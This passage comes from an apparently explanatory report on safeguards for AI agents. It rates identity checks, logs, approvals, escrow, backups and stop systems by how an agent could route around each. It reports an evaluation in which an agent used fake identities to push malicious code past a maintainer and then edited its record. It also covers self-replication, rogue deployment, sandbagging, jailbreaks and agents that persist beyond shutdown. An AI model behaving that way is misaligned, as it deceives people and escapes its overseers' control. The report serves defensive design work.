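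1. Is the enforcement point beyond the agent's influence? An agent that can edit its own software could raise a spending limit there, but not one in the bank's software.
2. Does the feature work without the agent's cooperation? An instruction to ask before spending depends on the agent asking, whereas a bank can hold every large payment.
3. Can the agent reach the same result another way? Blocking its card achieves little if it can also pay by bank transfer.
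4. Does the feature act before the harm is final? A manager can reject an order before it leaves the firm, but nobody can make a competitor forget a price list.
5. Does it fail closed? If the approval system breaks down, payments should wait instead of going through unchecked.

The answers in the next table are inferences from each feature's design, not test results. "Yes" is a good answer in every column except the one about other routes.

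| Feature | Beyond the agent's influence? | Works without its cooperation? | Another route to the same result? | Acts before the harm is final? | Fails closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared ID | No | No | Yes, by giving no ID or a false one | Rarely | No |
| Signed ID that a service requires | Yes | Yes | Yes, through another service or a stolen ID | Yes | Yes, if the service refuses visitors without one |
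| Optional agent channel | Yes | No | Yes, through the ordinary website | Only for agents that use it | No |
| Activity log | Yes, if someone else keeps it | Yes, if other software writes it | Yes, by acting where nobody keeps a log | No | Only if the agent must stop when logging stops |
| Revocable credential | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a different credential | Only for later requests | Depends on the method |
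| Approval before an action | Yes, if separate software holds the action | Yes | Yes, by misleading the approver or using an unguarded tool | Yes | Yes, if silence means refusal |
| Stop on model output | Yes, while the operator runs the model | Yes | Yes, by running elsewhere | Only for later actions | Yes, in Control Room |
| Backup | Yes, if the agent can't alter it | Yes | Yes, by causing harm that no copy can repair | No | Does not apply |
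| Escrow | Yes | Yes | Yes, by deceiving the judge or arranging direct payment | Yes, for the payment | Yes for the buyer, if an expired deal brings a refund |
| Certificate | Yes, if counterparties check it | Partly, because tests can miss hidden abilities | Yes, with counterparties that don't check | Yes | Yes, if counterparties refuse uncertified agents |
| Incident report | Yes | Yes | Yes, by causing harm that nobody notices | Rarely | No |

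Each feature leaves another route open, so none would hold alone against an agent that keeps looking for one. The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA similarly advise companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their controls, according to National Law Review.

### IDs and channels that an agent can decline

Self-declared IDs and optional channels are probably the weakest features, because an agent can simply not use them. They still help with mistakes. If the purchasing agent honestly declares its ID, the supplier can ask the vendor about the odd order.

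In his talk, Chan suggested that websites could make agent IDs compulsory by using anti-bot software to block every agent without a valid one. The software would first have to recognise agents, and Chan and colleagues point out that this depends on whether agents' behaviour can be distinguished from that of people and other bots. A rule that applies only to agents will therefore probably catch fewer of them as they get better at imitating people. A service could instead demand an ID from every visitor, but its human customers would lose some privacy.

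A required channel has a similar weakness. An agent can write an ordinary program that contacts the service on its behalf, and the service may not be able to tell that program from other software.

### The UK's 122 test runs

Some of the most detailed evidence on agents that look for other routes comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a *cyber range*, a simulated network built for such tests. The evaluation consisted of 122 runs, with seven models and two ranges. AISI isolated the agents from its other systems but gave them access to the live internet so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

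In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the challenge and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of a sustained effort by one agent running on Mythos 5. It tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left behind accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

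Several features in the table would have faced difficulties here. A self-declared ID would have been useless against an agent that invented identities. The edited activity is a reason to keep logs where an agent can't change them. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on July 28, and staff ended every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on July 25.

The maintainer's review worked better because a person had to approve the code before it could enter the project. The project had presumably adopted this rule for human contributors, so the safeguard did not depend on recognising an agent. But AISI warned that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance. A busier maintainer, or one dealing with a more persuasive agent, could have approved the code.

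The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. AISI had removed safeguards that public versions of the models have, and had not told the agents to avoid contacting people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond it. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI doesn't yet know when the main agent understood that its targets were real.

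The case is also hard to classify. The agents were pursuing the goal AISI had set them, but by means AISI would have rejected, so it falls between an error and misalignment. The maintainer didn't need to know which it was. This is an advantage of safeguards that check an action instead of trying to establish its motive.

AISI is now adding finer network access controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during an evaluation. Both would move enforcement to before the harm occurs.

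### Credentials that nobody gave the agent

The firm can revoke the token it gave the purchasing agent, but not an account that the agent opened under an invented name or one that another agent left for it. The UK runs included both kinds of account.

The company that hosts such an account can close it once someone finds it. AISI worked with GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, to remove what the agents had left there. An operator relying on this approach has to find every account, and a more capable agent could presumably create more of them and hide them better.

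A stronger design would block connections by default. If the purchasing agent can reach only the stock database, the bank and three approved suppliers, it can't open an account anywhere else. Its operator then has to maintain a short list of permitted services instead of finding an unknown number of forbidden accounts. One drawback is that the agent can't look for a fourth supplier. The restriction is also incomplete, because an approved service may pass on messages or run programs for its users.

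### Could an agent leave the operator's machines?

A stop on model output works only while the operator controls the machines that run the model. An agent could escape it by *self-replicating*, or installing a working copy of itself on another computer. The October practices name the copying of a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as a particular concern. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer.

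AISI measures some of the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that cover obtaining weights and computing power, copying the model onto a machine, and remaining there. The tasks include passing the identity checks required for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

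The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep their access. This order is awkward for infrastructure because identity checks and payment controls are supposed to block the skills that improved first.

The tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. But it might try again after a failure if nobody had detected the first attempt. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

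*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also measures only ability, not inclination. It cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which an agent using Qwen2.5-32B, a model anyone can download, replicated in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target machine. In the 2026 paper, agents broke into a machine and then installed a complete working copy of themselves there. The paper claims to be the first to combine these two steps.

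*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three members of the team independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered that property fully, and whether its findings would apply outside the laboratory. They called the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies had opposite results. They rated the evidence on strategic deception as stronger, but only "weakly plausible".

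These labels rate the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it can't reflect the UK runs of July 2026. Uuk and colleagues note that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions.

METR has studied a related danger, the *rogue deployment*, in which a model starts an unauthorised copy or process inside the AI company. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes advanced models as remarkably bad at some parts of this, including hiding information from the AI systems that monitored them. Operators shouldn't rely on that weakness lasting. The evidence is strong enough to justify designing stop systems for agents that try to survive outside an operator's machines, though it doesn't establish that today's agents could do so for long.

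### Agents that no operator controls

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine agents that could pay for their own operation and continue without any human sponsor. They describe four levels of independence:

| Level | What the agent can do | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with a sponsor's accounts and money | Ending its process or revoking its credentials |
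| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | Closing the machine or account that hosts it |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other machines | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Also revise its methods and code | The same, but countermeasures may stop working as it adapts |

Most of the features in this reference work well at Level 1. At Level 2, revoking a sponsor's credentials no longer deprives the agent of money, though someone can still shut down its host. At Level 3, shutting down one host isn't enough. The copies persist if

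*λ*(spawn) > *λ*(takedown)

where *λ*(spawn) is the rate at which new working copies appear and *λ*(takedown) is the rate at which someone removes them. Suppose there are ten copies, each starts another every five days on average, and each survives for an average of ten days. The expected number grows by about 10% a day and reaches 200 after a month. If hosting companies cut the average survival to three days, fewer than one copy would be left on average. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that controls don't have to catch every copy immediately to be useful.

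The agent also has to earn money. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, the best agent, Manus, completed only 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. Qu and colleagues also cite one user's claim that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Neither result suggests that an agent could thrive independently, although both are now fairly old. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could still survive by being profitable in one narrow field, or only some of the time.

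Such an agent may be most likely to come from someone who releases it deliberately, for profit or as an experiment. Qu and colleagues assume that the agent keeps the goal its developer gave it, so it could cause problems without being misaligned. A developer who wanted it to be hard to stop would leave out the oversight layer and the kill switch. Downloadable models make this easier. AISI found that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals, and the model's developer can't repair copies that others already hold.

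Once an agent has no cooperative operator, hosting companies, payment services and the agent's counterparties must provide the remaining defences. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual automated purchases of computing, making fully automated participation more expensive, and requiring proof of a human in sensitive settings. They also want courts to be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds. A payment company could obey such an order, but nobody can disable most cryptocurrency wallets through the blockchain itself, so the practical targets would be the exchanges and shops where the agent spends its money.

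Chan and colleagues suggest incident reports as another source of information, because no intermediary can monitor an agent running on someone's own hardware. The people and agents it deals with can still report what it does. It is not yet clear which organisation should respond to these reports, and a victim's report is of limited use if nobody can close the agent's accounts.

Qu and colleagues conclude that central controls would affect how common independent agents are, but not whether they exist. That seems right, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the controls. Fraud persists despite bank checks, and there would probably be much more of it without them.

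### Backups that the agent can't alter

Backups that the agent's credentials can't access should hold up well, because the agent's skill at other tasks then matters less. But an agent could still get around this protection if it were able to break into the backup system or trick an administrator into deleting the copies.

A patient agent could also make small changes to the stock database and wait until the last clean backup expired. To catch this, the firm could regularly compare the database with something the agent doesn't control, such as a physical count of the monitors. Backups don't help if the agent's aim is to copy confidential data.

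### Judges that an agent could deceive

Escrow keeps the money out of the seller's reach, but an agent can still try to get paid by deceiving the judge. A more capable seller may produce more convincing false evidence, which makes the judge more likely to miss the fraud. If the chance of a miss rises from 20% to 90%, then by the earlier formula the stake needed to deter fraud on an $8,000 payment rises from $2,000 to $72,000, which few honest sellers would accept.

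A more capable AI judge won't necessarily solve this problem. AISI found *universal jailbreaks* in every system it tested. These attacks get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. They became harder to find in at least one field. For requests about biological weapons, an expert needed 10 minutes to find one for one model and more than 7 hours for a model released six months later.

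AISI attributed such differences to the effort developers put into safeguards. The models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097). These tests concerned harmful requests, not escrow, but a model that judges deliveries could plausibly have the same weakness. The parties would be safer with a condition that ordinary software can check, or with an inspector who examines the goods rather than the seller's description of them.

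Certificates are also vulnerable to *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to, and found that its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. It had not detected a model sandbagging unprompted during testing. If models start to do so, certificates that an agent lacks some ability would be the most vulnerable. A certificate that the agent has no bank-transfer tool would be more robust, because a certifier can inspect the tools without relying on the agent's performance.

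Approval before an action also depends on the approver's judgement. A bank clerk who sees only the payee and the amount can still reject a payment above a fixed limit. If the clerk also reads the agent's explanation, a persuasive agent could change the decision. For high-stakes actions, it may therefore be safer to give the approver facts from other systems and leave out the agent's explanation.

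### Could today's infrastructure help stronger agents?

Infrastructure built for fairly weak agents may make their successors more dangerous. A supplier that takes orders only from people it knows is hard for any agent to use. If it starts taking orders from agents, accepts their payments and recognises their IDs, its customers' agents can buy goods without human help. A stronger, misaligned successor could then inherit its predecessor's accounts, money and good reputation.

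The literature supports parts of this objection. An independent agent would need to make payments without human involvement, and Qu and colleagues name AP2 and x402 as examples of how machines could do so. The description fits x402 better than AP2, whose mandates require a user's signature, at least in advance. Chan and colleagues expect identity binding to reduce barriers to adopting agents. They also warn that malicious prompts could spread through the channels agents use to communicate, and that better cooperation among agents could harm people outside the group.

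The main reply, which follows from Chan's proposal, is that an agent with no accountable person behind it has fewer places to act if websites refuse agents without valid IDs. Another reply comes from the UK runs, where agents reached real people through services built for human users, so withholding agent infrastructure would not have stopped them.

Closing routes reduces an agent's chance of getting past the safeguards. For a rough estimate, suppose the safeguard on each route stops the agent 95% of the time, independently of the others. An agent that tries each of *n* routes once gets through at least one with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 routes and 23% for five. A more capable agent would probably find more routes and have a better chance on each, so closing routes becomes more valuable as agents improve.

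This reply works only if the new route replaces old ones. A supplier that opens an agent channel but leaves its website equally open to agents has just added a route. It can close the website route by requiring agents to use the channel, provided it can enforce that rule. The strength of the objection depends largely on enforcement and on whether enough services take part.

Features also differ in how much they add to an agent's reach. This grouping is an inference from what each one allows or prevents:

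| Direct effect | Features |
|---|---|
| Mainly adds reach | Agent channels, shared communication protocols, payment protocols |
| Adds reach for some agents and restricts others | Required IDs, certificates, limited tokens, escrow |
| Only adds restraint | Revocation, stop systems, oversight layers, protected logs, backups, incident reporting |

A certificate, for example, gives the agent that holds it access that agents without one don't get. Escrow lets strangers trade with an agent they wouldn't otherwise trust, but only under agreed conditions.

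Even a feature that only restrains an agent can indirectly increase what the agent is able to do. For example, a firm that can restore its stock database may feel safe giving the purchasing agent more freedom. Chan and colleagues describe this as *moral hazard*, meaning that people take less care when they don't bear the full consequences of a failure. They warn that readily available rollbacks could weaken developers' incentives to build good oversight layers and users' incentives to monitor their agents.

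The objection is a stronger reason to build these features in a particular order than to build none of them. A payment protocol could require working revocation and spending limits from the start, because adding them will be harder once thousands of suppliers rely on the protocol.

A successor agent also shouldn't automatically inherit its predecessor's authority. If the vendor replaces the purchasing agent's model, a certificate tied to the old software may stop matching, but the agent's supplier accounts and API keys will probably keep working. The firm could make those credentials expire when the model changes, and limit the new agent to small, human-approved orders at first.
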